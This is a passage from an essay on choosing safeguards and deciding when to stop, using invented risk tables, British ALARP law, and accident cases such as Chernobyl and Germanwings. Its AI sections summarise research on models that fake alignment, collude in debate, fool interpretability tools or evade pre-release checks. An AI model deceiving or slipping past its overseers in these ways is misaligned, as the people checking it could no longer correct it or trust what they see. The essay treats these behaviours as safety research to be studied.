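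## How to choose which mechanisms to remove, and when to stop

Once a planner has rough probabilities for the mechanisms on a list, the simplest way to decide which to deal with first is to divide the risk each safeguard would remove by the weeks of work it needs, and start with the highest result. The table does this for five options on an imaginary project, using invented figures. In this example, a week has five working days and the mechanisms rarely coincide, so the total risk is roughly the sum of the individual risks.

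| Option | Percentage points of risk removed | Work | Points per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a patch that removes 80% of a 0.5% risk | 0.4 | 4 weeks | 0.10 |
| B: a patch that removes 90% of a 0.1% risk | 0.09 | 1 day | 0.45 |
| C: a patch that removes half of another 0.1% risk | 0.05 | 10 weeks | 0.005 |
| D: a barrier that halves thirty other 0.1% risks | 1.5 | 12 weeks | 0.125 |
| E: a redesign that removes the same thirty risks | 3.0 (1.5 after D) | 60 weeks | 0.05 (0.025 after D) |

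The planner should start with B, then do D and A. Ranking by probability alone would put A first, because its mechanism is five times as likely as any other on the list. B and C guard against equally likely mechanisms, but B removes risk 90 times as fast.

Ranking by rate can mislead when one option is very large. B, D and A together take just over 16 weeks and remove 1.99 points, and adding C raises the total only to 2.04. E alone removes 3 points, so it is the better choice if the team has 60 weeks and nothing else to do with them. But a team nearly always has other work it could do, most obviously on the main risk.

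### Why not work on the main risk instead?

A critic can object that effort belongs on the main risk, and that listing unlikely failures is a way of avoiding it. Nate Soares makes a similar complaint about alignment research in general in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). For him, the hard problem is that an AI system's abilities may suddenly start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while the aims it learned in training do not carry over. He wrote in an earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, that figuring out how to aim an AGI at all looked harder to him than deciding where to aim it.

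Soares reviews a series of research plans and argues that most either assume this problem away or try to get round it. He compares the field to one preparing for pandemics that ignores the real disaster scenarios and mostly encourages people to eat more healthily. He also compares it to a field of "contingency plans with no work going into a Plan A".

Soares, who was not writing about Murphyjitsu, doesn't dismiss small precautions. One of the plans would have AI systems ask people for guidance when their data are ambiguous. He doubts that this does much about the central problem, but he calls it a fine simple tool and says it would be embarrassing not to try it. He objects to how the field divides its effort, because he thought very few people were attempting the central problem.

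Suppose a week of work on the main risk lowers the total risk by 0.2 points. On the table's figures, the objection then holds for every mechanism except B. D and A would take 16 weeks and remove 1.9 points, whereas the same time spent on the main risk would remove 3.2. Even B would fall short if the main risk were 60 per cent, because its rate would drop to 40 per cent of 0.45, or 0.18 points a week.

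#### Diminishing returns

The 0.2 figure may fall, because the first researchers to study a problem can take the most promising approaches and later ones have to work on what is left. If an extra week on the main risk now removes only 0.11 points, D is a better use of that week, at least if the main risk is small enough that it barely changes D's rate. If the figure falls to 0.09, A is also a better use of the week than the main risk. The choice depends on how much the next week would achieve, which can be far below the average for all the weeks so far.

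This reply works only where many people are already working on the main risk. If Soares is right that hardly anybody is, the returns to working on it have not had much chance to fall, so his objection stands.

#### Different people, different rates

The best choice also depends on who is doing the work. A security engineer might remove 1.5 points of risk by spending 12 weeks building the barrier, but only 0.24 points by spending those weeks on the main risk, at 0.02 points a week. This fits the original proposal in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which was to use only some people's time.

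But a project can rely on this reply too much. It could spend the engineer's salary on another researcher, or the engineer could learn to do different work. Soares also says that most newcomers to alignment end up on research that has little to do with the hard problems. A list of small, well-defined tasks could make that worse by giving people who might have tackled the main risk something easier to finish.

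#### Failures that were easy to prevent

The blog post *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* ranks AI catastrophes by how embarrassing it would be to have let them happen. It points out that people sometimes fail to solve easy problems on the first try. When one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't help much that most people would have noticed the danger. If 50 people could make the same mistake, and each has a 99 per cent chance of noticing the danger, the chance that at least one misses it is about 40 per cent.

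The post responds to the objection that working on easy problems is undignified when the hard ones will kill everyone later. It compares the project to crossing the Grand Canyon on a tightrope without ever having practised. That would be foolish, but it would be more embarrassing to fall at the first step because nobody had checked the knots, thinking that was a way to avoid facing the drop.

Embarrassment shouldn't count as a separate reason in the ranking, because it doesn't make a catastrophe any worse. A failure is embarrassing mostly because it would have been easy to prevent, and that ease is already counted in B's favour in the table. The word "embarrassing" is still a useful reminder to look for jobs like B, which people may skip because the work is dull.

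Uncertain estimates also matter less for such jobs. B removes more than 0.2 points a week only if its mechanism has a probability of at least 0.044 per cent. The planner guessed 0.1 per cent, but the true probability could easily be below that threshold. If it is, the team has wasted one day, which would have removed 0.04 points of the main risk. A meeting about the estimate could use more staff time than the job itself. The planner can reject C without improving the estimate, because its mechanism would have to be 40 times as likely as estimated for the job to remove 0.2 points a week.

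### Patches, barriers and redesigns

In the labelling scheme from the section on finding mechanisms, two labellers mark each of a chatbot's answers and a program copies the results every night. This scheme could have a safeguard of each kind.

A patch would be a check that stops the nightly copy if "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped. It would take little work to add and be easy to test, but it wouldn't protect against any other fault.

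As a barrier, the team could mix into every batch 200 answers whose correct labels a separate group has already agreed on, and halt training if the scheme mislabels too many of them. This would catch swapped labels, a tired labeller, or a saboteur who doesn't know which answers are test answers. It would also catch bad instructions that both labellers followed, unless the separate group had used them too.

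A redesign changes the system so that it no longer depends on the thing that could fail. For example, the team could rebuild the label store so that nobody can alter a finished label, and anyone correcting one must add a new entry that a second person approves. A contractor with an old password, a hacker or a faulty script could then no longer quietly rewrite the data.

The table undervalues barriers because it counts only the listed mechanisms. Suppose the barrier also halves 2 points of risk from mechanisms that nobody has thought of. It then removes 2.5 points in 12 weeks, or 0.208 a week, which is slightly more than work on the main risk removes in the example. A patch doesn't reduce the risk from unlisted mechanisms. The planner can't measure this extra benefit of barriers directly, but can estimate it roughly from past surprises.

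Whether a redesign is worth doing depends heavily on when it is done. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that a measure it would require in a new plant may not be reasonable to add to an old one, even if every new plant now has it. If the redesign in the table takes 60 weeks because the system already exists, it might have taken six before the system was built. It would then have removed 0.5 points a week and ranked first, ahead of even the one-day patch.

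### Relying on fewer assumptions

In a dialogue for MIRI, Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary paranoia from security mindset, which gives another reason to favour redesigns. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks, including clever ones, and blocks each of them. Someone with security mindset looks for the assumptions the system's safety depends on and tries to do without as many as possible.

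The password example from the first section shows the difference. When passwords are stored in an encrypted file with a hidden key, the computer recovers a password at every login, and safety depends on assuming that no attacker can trick it into doing so. One-way hashes make that assumption unnecessary. According to the website Educated Guesswork, the designers of the UNIX operating system adopted them because any flaw that exposed a file of plain passwords would have let a user log in as anyone else, including the administrator.

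The dialogue borrows another example from a blog on technology policy. Companies used to send customers email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including returned messages with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. It is safer for a company to make sure no replies go there than to work out in advance which replies might be dangerous, because it could miss some.

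Yudkowsky applies the idea to an AGI that might discover a dangerous ability very quickly. If an operator has to notice this and press a button, safety depends on the operator acting in time. Requiring the system to wait for approval before using any new ability removes that dependence, provided the restriction works.

A Murphyjitsu list is close to what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, because it pairs each imagined failure with a safeguard. A planner can move closer to security mindset by noting beside each failure the assumption that would have to be false for it to happen. If twelve failures would all require "only authorised people can change the labels" to be false, the planner should consider a single redesign before patching each failure separately.

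Removing assumptions has limits too. Yudkowsky says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. He doesn't object to extra defences, only to relying on several weak ones. In his example, an amateur encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes in succession, expecting that an attacker can't break them all, and an intern at the National Security Agency cracks it in an afternoon.

### Would alignment techniques fail together?

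Nobody has an equivalent of the password hash for alignment, so developers combine several imperfect techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

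Even an unlikely common cause can make the first figure far too low. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques at once, the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent, or 100 million times the estimate that assumes independence. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely reduce the chance of disaster.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models:

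- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI, which follows written principles, to supply some or all of the ratings.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

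They find that all three techniques share five of the seven weaknesses. Each may fail if AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps, if a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Each may also fail because of emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. A developer who uses all three therefore has less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would provide.

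Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining AI debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which may expose deception but could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that learned early on to deceive might fool it. Dung and Mai think the two together would cover almost all the weaknesses, though they say both depend on the model's good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

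Scientist AI is the only one of the seven techniques that avoids that last weakness. It is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

Dung and Mai base these judgements on argument and call them highly exploratory. The judgements are also not entirely consistent. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs and trains a stronger AI on the results. Dung and Mai write that this technique may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table lists it as prone to neither. Two techniques that share a weakness might fail in the same conditions, but they won't necessarily. The analysis gives no probabilities, so it can't show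 whether the chance that a real set of safeguards all fail is closer to one in ten or one in 10 billion.

A useful rule is to add the safeguard that leaves the lowest risk of all the safeguards failing together, even if another candidate is more reliable on its own. Suppose the existing technique fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a candidate that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the existing technique also fails, leaves a 5 per cent risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the existing technique, leaves a 2 per cent risk, so it is the better choice.

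#### Checks after training

Dung and Mai consider ways of training and designing a model, but not tests or monitoring. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, relies mainly on tests and monitoring. It proposes about half a dozen "largely-independent" lines of defence, including audits of a model's internal workings, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If one of them shows signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. According to the essay, probably no AI system of roughly human-expert ability could evade all the checks at once, but this is not guaranteed, and there is less reason for confidence about systems that reason much better than people.

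The essay also acknowledges that repeated use weakens the checks. Suppose a flawed model has a 1 per cent chance of passing them all, a sound model always passes, and the developer retrains until something passes. If one training run in ten produces a sound model, about 8 per cent of the models that pass will be flawed. If only one run in a hundred does, about half of the models that pass will be flawed. The same checks can therefore be reassuring or nearly useless, depending on how often training produces a sound model, which is what the developer wanted to find out. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks it proposes might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three of them, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

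A common cause of failure can also come from outside the AI system. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* describes a war, pandemic or earthquake that puts many AI models at once in conditions they were never trained for. The people who should be watching the models are distracted, and the number of simultaneous problems overwhelms monitoring that could handle ordinary ones. To judge whether two safeguards are independent, a planner should therefore ask how such an event would affect both of them.

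### When would failure be surprising enough?

Everyday Murphyjitsu has a stopping rule, the surprise check, but some people never pass it. One reader of *Day 10* found that the likeliest way for any plan to fail was always "I just run out of energy and focus", or anxiety. Nothing could reliably prevent either, so failure never became surprising. The reader decided to aim for a plan as close to failproof as possible. Another reader had done about ten rounds on an important plan and still hadn't finished.

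A third reader replaced the feeling of shock with a list of acceptable explanations for failure: the planner foresaw the cause and accepted it, an assumption the planner had written down proved false, or a rare outside event such as a stock market crash disrupted the plan. Any other failure should be extremely surprising, and the planner should be able to say which belief was mistaken.

This version suits a safety planner better because it produces a written record of the residual risk (the probability of failure that remains after the safeguards are in place), whereas the original check produces only a feeling. But it still sets no limit on the risk the planner may accept. A planner could list "terrorist on the team" and the other 99 entries as foreseen and accepted reasons, then stop with the whole 9.5 per cent risk still there. The category of outside shocks is also too lenient for a project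 that gets only one try.

### The British rule of gross disproportion

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard safety specialists call "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The main case, from 1949, concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine, according to HSE. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

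HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Inspectors usually skip this calculation and ask whether the employer follows established good practice. If a new technology has no established good practice, the employer has to compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

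Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the British rule can require an employer to take a precaution even when its costs exceed its benefits. HSE's guide to cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors, who start from the view that costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is two where the risk is low and ten where it is high. HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider.

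To apply the rule to the ranking table, suppose that a week of work costs £5,000 and that failure would cost £8 million. The one-day patch costs £1,000 and removes £7,200 of expected loss, so any version of the rule requires it. The same is true of the barrier and patch A. If the barrier is already in place, the redesign costs £300,000 and removes a further £120,000 of expected loss. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the British rule with a factor of two, but a factor of three would require it. Patch C costs £50,000 and removes £4,000 of expected loss, so the planner can refuse it even with a factor of ten.

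The trade magazine SHP reports that Lord Mance, in the lead judgment of a later case, criticised the gross disproportion test for placing "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Another SHP article, *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, quotes judges who held that the employer's duty concerns material risks that "any reasonable person would appreciate". Many entries on a Murphyjitsu list would not fit that description, so the law probably requires much less of employers than Shlegeris wants from AI safety researchers.

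A bigger difficulty for AI safety is that a planner who follows the rule may never have a reason to stop. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, even patch C saves 4 million lives on average for ten weeks of work. No realistic amount of money or work is grossly disproportionate to that. The reason to leave C alone is that the team would save more lives by spending those ten weeks on something else, and the British rule doesn't include that comparison.

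### Thresholds and risk matrices

Some planners set a probability threshold in advance and ignore every mechanism below it. This saves time, but it ignores both the work a safeguard takes and the number of mechanisms below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 per cent, the planner in the example would keep only the mechanism behind patch A. She would drop the other 32, which account for 3.2 of the list's 3.7 percentage points of risk, and with them the one-day patch that removed the most risk for the work it took. Describing a danger in finer detail would also put more of its risk below the threshold, as the earlier discussion of treating small chances as zero showed.

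A probability threshold can still help shorten a very long list, if the planner adds up the probabilities of the mechanisms below it. If they make up a large share of the total probability of failure, the threshold is too high. Any mechanism that somebody could fix in a day should stay on the list, however unlikely it is.

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each square has a colour or rating, typically green for acceptable and red for urgent. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

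For example, suppose the bands change at probabilities of 1 and 10 per cent and at 10 and 100 deaths. A 0.9 per cent chance of 90 deaths falls in the low band for probability and the middle band for severity. A 1.1 per cent chance of 11 deaths is in the middle band for both, so it gets the higher rating. But the expected number of deaths is 0.81 for the first risk and only 0.12 for the second.

Cox found that typical risk matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When more frequent risks are less severe, as is common in safety work, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. He also argued that the ratings don't show how to divide a budget, because that depends on what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes.

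In the example project, all the mechanisms lead to the same catastrophe, so the severity bands don't distinguish them. Each of the thirty 0.1 per cent risks might get its own green square, and the grid wouldn't show that together they make up 3 percentage points of risk or that one barrier would halve them. The factor-of-ten bands in the section on estimating are also coarse, so each entry there has a working figure that the planner can add to the others.

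### Stopping when the time is worth more elsewhere

The ranking table suggests a better stopping rule for most safety planners, which is to stop when the best remaining option would remove less risk per week than their other work could. A researcher who can lower the main risk by 0.2 points a week should do the one-day patch and then return to the main risk. The security engineer, who can lower it by only 0.02 points a week, should do the one-day patch, the barrier and patch A. The engineer could also reasonably begin the redesign, which still removes 0.025 points a week, but neither person should do patch C.

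Because the rates are guesses, the planner should repeat the calculation with different ones. HSE recommends this particularly to employers who use a cost-benefit analysis to show that they don't need to do more. The engineer's decision to begin the redesign would change if its rate were only a fifth lower than estimated, so it would be sensible to check that rate before committing 60 weeks to the work.

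When the team stops working on the list, it should write down each remaining mechanism, its estimated probability and the reason for leaving it. HSE expects employers to review new methods of control from time to time and to strengthen their precautions if sound evidence shows that a hazard is more dangerous than they thought. It also allows them to relax precautions if the hazard is less dangerous than they thought. The team can use its written record to do the same when circumstances change, for example when a new tool would let it finish patch C in a day.

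## What safeguards cost, and how they cause failures

A safeguard takes working time and can cause failures of its own. If it guards against something very unlikely, it can make the plan more dangerous even if it rarely causes them.

Suppose a safeguard removes 80 per cent of a 0.1 per cent risk. That lowers the total risk by 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250, so the safeguard does harm overall if it adds more new risk than that. In general, if a failure mechanism has probability *p*, and a safeguard removes a share *r* of it but adds a new risk *a*, the safeguard helps only if *a* is less than *r* × *p*. This rule assumes that the new failure would be as bad as the old one. If it would do a tenth of the harm, *a* can be up to ten times as large.

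The less likely a mechanism is, the less new risk a safeguard against it can add before it does more harm than good. A safeguard that removes 80 per cent of a 20 per cent main risk can add almost 16 percentage points of new risk and still reduce the total. If it removes 80 per cent of a 1 in 100,000 risk, it must add less than 1 in 125,000.

A team can seldom show from experience that a safeguard meets such a limit. If it has installed similar safeguards *n* times without a disaster, it can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of disaster per installation is below about 3 ÷ *n*. It would need about 3,750 installations without a disaster to show that the patch adds less than a 1 in 1,250 chance of disaster, but only about 18 to show that the safeguard against the main risk meets its limit.

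The planner can instead estimate the new risk in steps. Take the check that stops the nightly copy of labels if "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped. Suppose it has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a serious bug, and such a bug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the catastrophe. The added risk is 1 in 20,000, so the check passes easily. If such a bug had a 1 in 50 chance of leading to the catastrophe, the added risk would be 1 in 1,000 and the check would not pass. Most safeguards have bugs, so the added risk depends heavily on how much damage a broken one can do.

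### Chernobyl: testing the emergency power

Chernobyl's designers planned for the unlikely combination of a burst in the main cooling circuit and a total loss of electricity. The emergency cooling pumps would draw power from the turbine as it slowed down. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a test of this arrangement. Tests at Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the slowing turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough, and engineers tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is the fullest official account and reprints two Soviet inquiries.

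The next attempt, at Unit 4 on 26 April 1986, destroyed the reactor. The operators had meant to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power had dropped to 30 and they could raise it only to 200. They went ahead anyway, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. The test plan also required them to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours without it. The advisers don't think disconnecting the cooling system contributed to the accident.

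Four of the eight main pumps drew their power from the turbine. As the turbine slowed, less water flowed through the core and more of it turned to steam, which speeds up the chain reaction in this type of reactor. Then the emergency shutdown system drove the control rods into a reactor that the test had already made unstable. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, with a column of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the descending graphite pushed the water out, the reaction sped up in the lower core. The advisers say that nobody knows for certain what started the final surge, but that the rods probably contributed decisively.

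One of the Soviet inquiries found that engineers discovered the flaw in the rods by experiment in late 1983, while starting up Chernobyl 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The inquiry also lists a 1977 proposal for counteracting the flaw, so the designers may have suspected it earlier. After the experiments, the chief design engineer told other plants that he would change the design, but he did not. He also proposed a rule that operators should fully withdraw no more than 150 rods, but the plants never adopted it.

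An older rule required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and they broke it. They believed its purpose was to keep the power evenly distributed. They probably didn't know the current figure, because the computer that calculated it took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the controls.

The claim about calculation fits another flaw better. Calculations in 1980 showed that the reaction would run away if steam replaced the cooling water, yet no rule forbade running the reactor at low power, where it was least stable.

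Critics of Murphyjitsu can point to the test as a precaution that did harm. But engineers had also found an unlikely way for the rods to cause a failure, and had worked out several ways to remove it. They left the rods unchanged at least partly because of what the IAEA's advisers described as an apparently "widespread view" that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

### Viking 1: saving the batteries

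*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, by Yudkowsky, includes the example of a battery update that cut off contact with the Viking 1 lander. The update was a response to a likely danger. Mudgway (1983) reports in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that three of the lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity by January 1982. Experts reviewed the problem in August and recommended a new way to recondition the batteries, which included discharging them to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time.

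Engineers sent the new commands on 19 November. The commands overwrote the lander's settings for pointing its main antenna, so the antenna stopped pointing at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna.

The lander also had a safeguard against losing its last receiver. Ten months earlier, engineers had programmed it to transmit by itself if eight planned contacts passed without a command from Earth. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) gives 5 May 1983 as the date engineers would listen for this signal. But the lander could transmit only through the misdirected antenna, so the same error had disabled this safeguard.

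The update may still have been a reasonable risk. Suppose the batteries had a 50 per cent chance of ending the mission and the new commands would have halved it. The update would then have removed 25 percentage points of risk, so a 5 per cent chance of a fatal mistake would have been acceptable. The engineers put the commands in the wrong place in memory, and they could have caught the error by comparing the new addresses with those already in use.

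### Fermi 1: catching molten fuel

A safeguard at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, caused a small version of the accident it was meant to contain. The designers worried that if the core melted, fuel might collect beneath it and start a new chain reaction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016), they added cone-shaped guides to the reactor floor at a late stage to direct the sodium and spread out any molten fuel, and covered them with heat-resistant zirconium. The nuclear engineer Touran (2022) dates this to 1959 and says it was a precaution against a break in the vessel or a complete loss of coolant.

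Two of the six covers broke loose, and the sodium carried them upwards. One came to rest against the underside of the core. In June 1966, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, workers noticed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected. By August some readings were 40 to 47 per cent above the rest, and the operators moved assemblies around to even out the temperatures. On 5 October they raised the power again, and two assemblies partly melted. According to Touran, 97 per cent of their coolant was blocked.

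The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that workers later removed the guides because they had no useful safety function. If that is right, the covers removed almost no risk, so almost any risk they added was too much. The operators also added a new safeguard, fitting guards at the coolant inlets to prevent another blockage. A committee letter in the files of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes these guards as an improvement in safety.

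### Germanwings 9525: keeping hijackers out

Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after hijackers took over four American airliners on 11 September 2001. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The captain could not break down the reinforced door, and all 150 people on board died when the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps.

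The door's designers had foreseen that pilots might fall unconscious, so crew members could open it from outside with an emergency code. Because a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, a cockpit switch let a pilot block it. Each addition makes sense on its own, but together they gave a single pilot complete control over who could enter.

France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in their final report (2016) that the co-pilot had crashed the plane deliberately and that the door had prevented anyone from reaching him in time. They did not recommend weakening the door. After the crash, European regulators advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. German airlines dropped this practice in 2017, partly because it meant opening the door for longer and giving more people access to the cockpit.

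The door may still have prevented more deaths than it has caused, since about 3,000 people died in the attacks that led to it. Applying the break-even rule requires knowing how many hijackings the door has prevented, and there is no record of the attackers it deterred.

### What accident reports leave out

The same difficulty affects all four cases. Suppose a thousand plants install a safeguard that prevents ten accidents and causes one. Investigators will write a long report on the accident it caused, but nobody will write about the ten it prevented. A reader of such reports would think the safeguard does only harm, even though it has reduced accidents by nine.

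The cases therefore show how a safeguard can do damage, but not how often it does. To estimate how often, a planner would need to compare similar systems with and without the safeguard, or record every time it acts and whether it should have. The record should include small failures, because there will be too few large ones to give a reliable estimate.

### What happens to the people

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes ways backups can make an organisation less safe. One of his worries about proposals to put more guards at nuclear sites is that a guard may be a thief or a terrorist. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one, a site with ten guards has about a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one, and a site with twenty has about a 2 per cent chance. The extra ten guards make the site safer only if they reduce the danger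 from outsiders by more than they add from inside.

People may also take less care when they know someone else is checking. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 5 per cent of bad labels. Two such reviewers, working independently, would together miss only 0.25 per cent. But if each relies on the other and starts to miss 25 per cent, together they will miss about 6 per cent, more than one careful reviewer alone.

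Sagan's third worry is that an organisation will use its extra protection as a reason to take more risk. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal at each joint of its booster rockets, and confidence in that seal helped managers justify launching in unusually cold weather. Sagan's evidence is mostly case histories, so it has the same limits as the four accidents above. But his argument gives planners a reason to measure how careful people are after a change, instead of assuming they will work as they did before.

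#### Safety clutter

*Safety Clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) studies procedures, documents and meetings that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Clutter builds up when two forms collect the same information, when people apply a rule for one dangerous task to harmless ones, or when instructions are more detailed than the work requires. It is easy to add a procedure after an accident but harder to remove one, because whoever removes it may be blamed for the next accident.

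Their evidence comes from examples within organisations, and they do not measure how much clutter changes accident rates. Still, Murphyjitsu could easily produce clutter, since someone who lists 100 failure mechanisms may add a patch for each. Those 100 patches would form 4,950 pairs, and the two patches in any pair might interfere with each other, as the battery commands did with the antenna settings on Viking 1. Testing each patch alone would not reveal such interference.

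#### Alarms that nobody answers

Even a good alarm for a rare event goes off mostly when nothing is wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 batches of labels is dangerous, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of the dangerous batches but goes off for 1 per cent of the sound ones. In 100,000 batches, it will give 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If only 1 batch in 100,000 is dangerous, it will give about a thousand false alarms for each correct one, and a reviewer may go for years without seeing a real case.

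Hospitals have this problem on a large scale. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. About 89 per cent of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. They did not count missed emergencies, but it is hard to believe that nurses could respond carefully to every alarm.

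Staff may also switch alarms off. At Chernobyl, operators could suppress alarms and bypass automatic shutdowns by connecting wires between terminals, and their procedures sometimes allowed it. The IAEA's advisers thought this was treated too lightly, both in the procedures and by the operators.

### How fear distorts the choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome provokes strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and think little about how likely it is. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and $10 when it was 99 per cent. To avoid losing $20 at the same chances, the typical answers were $1 and $18.

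A planning team that reacts in the same way will spend nearly as much effort guarding against a terrorist among the labellers as against faulty written instructions, even if it thinks the instructions are 100 times as likely to cause the failure. Writing a probability beside each mechanism helps only if the team uses those probabilities to divide its effort.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein criticises the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulators to act against any possible harm without waiting for proof. He argues that it forbids every option, including the precaution itself. For example, approving a new drug might harm the patients who take it, but holding it back might harm those it would have cured. The principle seems to favour one option only because people notice just one of the two risks. Sunstein accepts weaker versions, such as the view that a lack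 of proof is no excuse for doing nothing, and he supports special precautions against catastrophes.

His criticism applies to a planner who asks of each mechanism only "Could this happen?" and then adds a safeguard. It doesn't defeat Murphyjitsu, because a planner who applies the break-even rule considers the risks of adding a safeguard as well as the risks of leaving it out.

Fear can also push people towards something more dangerous. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year. A planning team can make a similar mistake if it rejects an option it has studied closely and chooses one whose dangers nobody has listed.

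Delay adds risk whenever something dangerous keeps running in the meantime. Suppose an old system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each month that it stays in use. A patch removes 0.08 percentage points of risk from its replacement but delays the changeover by a month, so the total risk rises by 0.02 points. If developers can switch the old system off while they work, the delay no longer adds this risk, though there may be other drawbacks.

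### Does postponing a failure make it worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safeguards can also do harm by working. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would then fall from a height that might kill her.

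Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we add safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

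If all four premises are true, we should not add the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, and say that anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant must choose a premise to reject. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time.

#### Is failure certain?

Cappelen and colleagues first consider optimistic critics, who think that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Christiano and Marks, who expect developers to learn a great deal from weaker systems, would probably have some sympathy with this view. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that destruction doesn't require the precision that safety does, and that even if safety and danger stay evenly matched, danger will sometimes get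 ahead.

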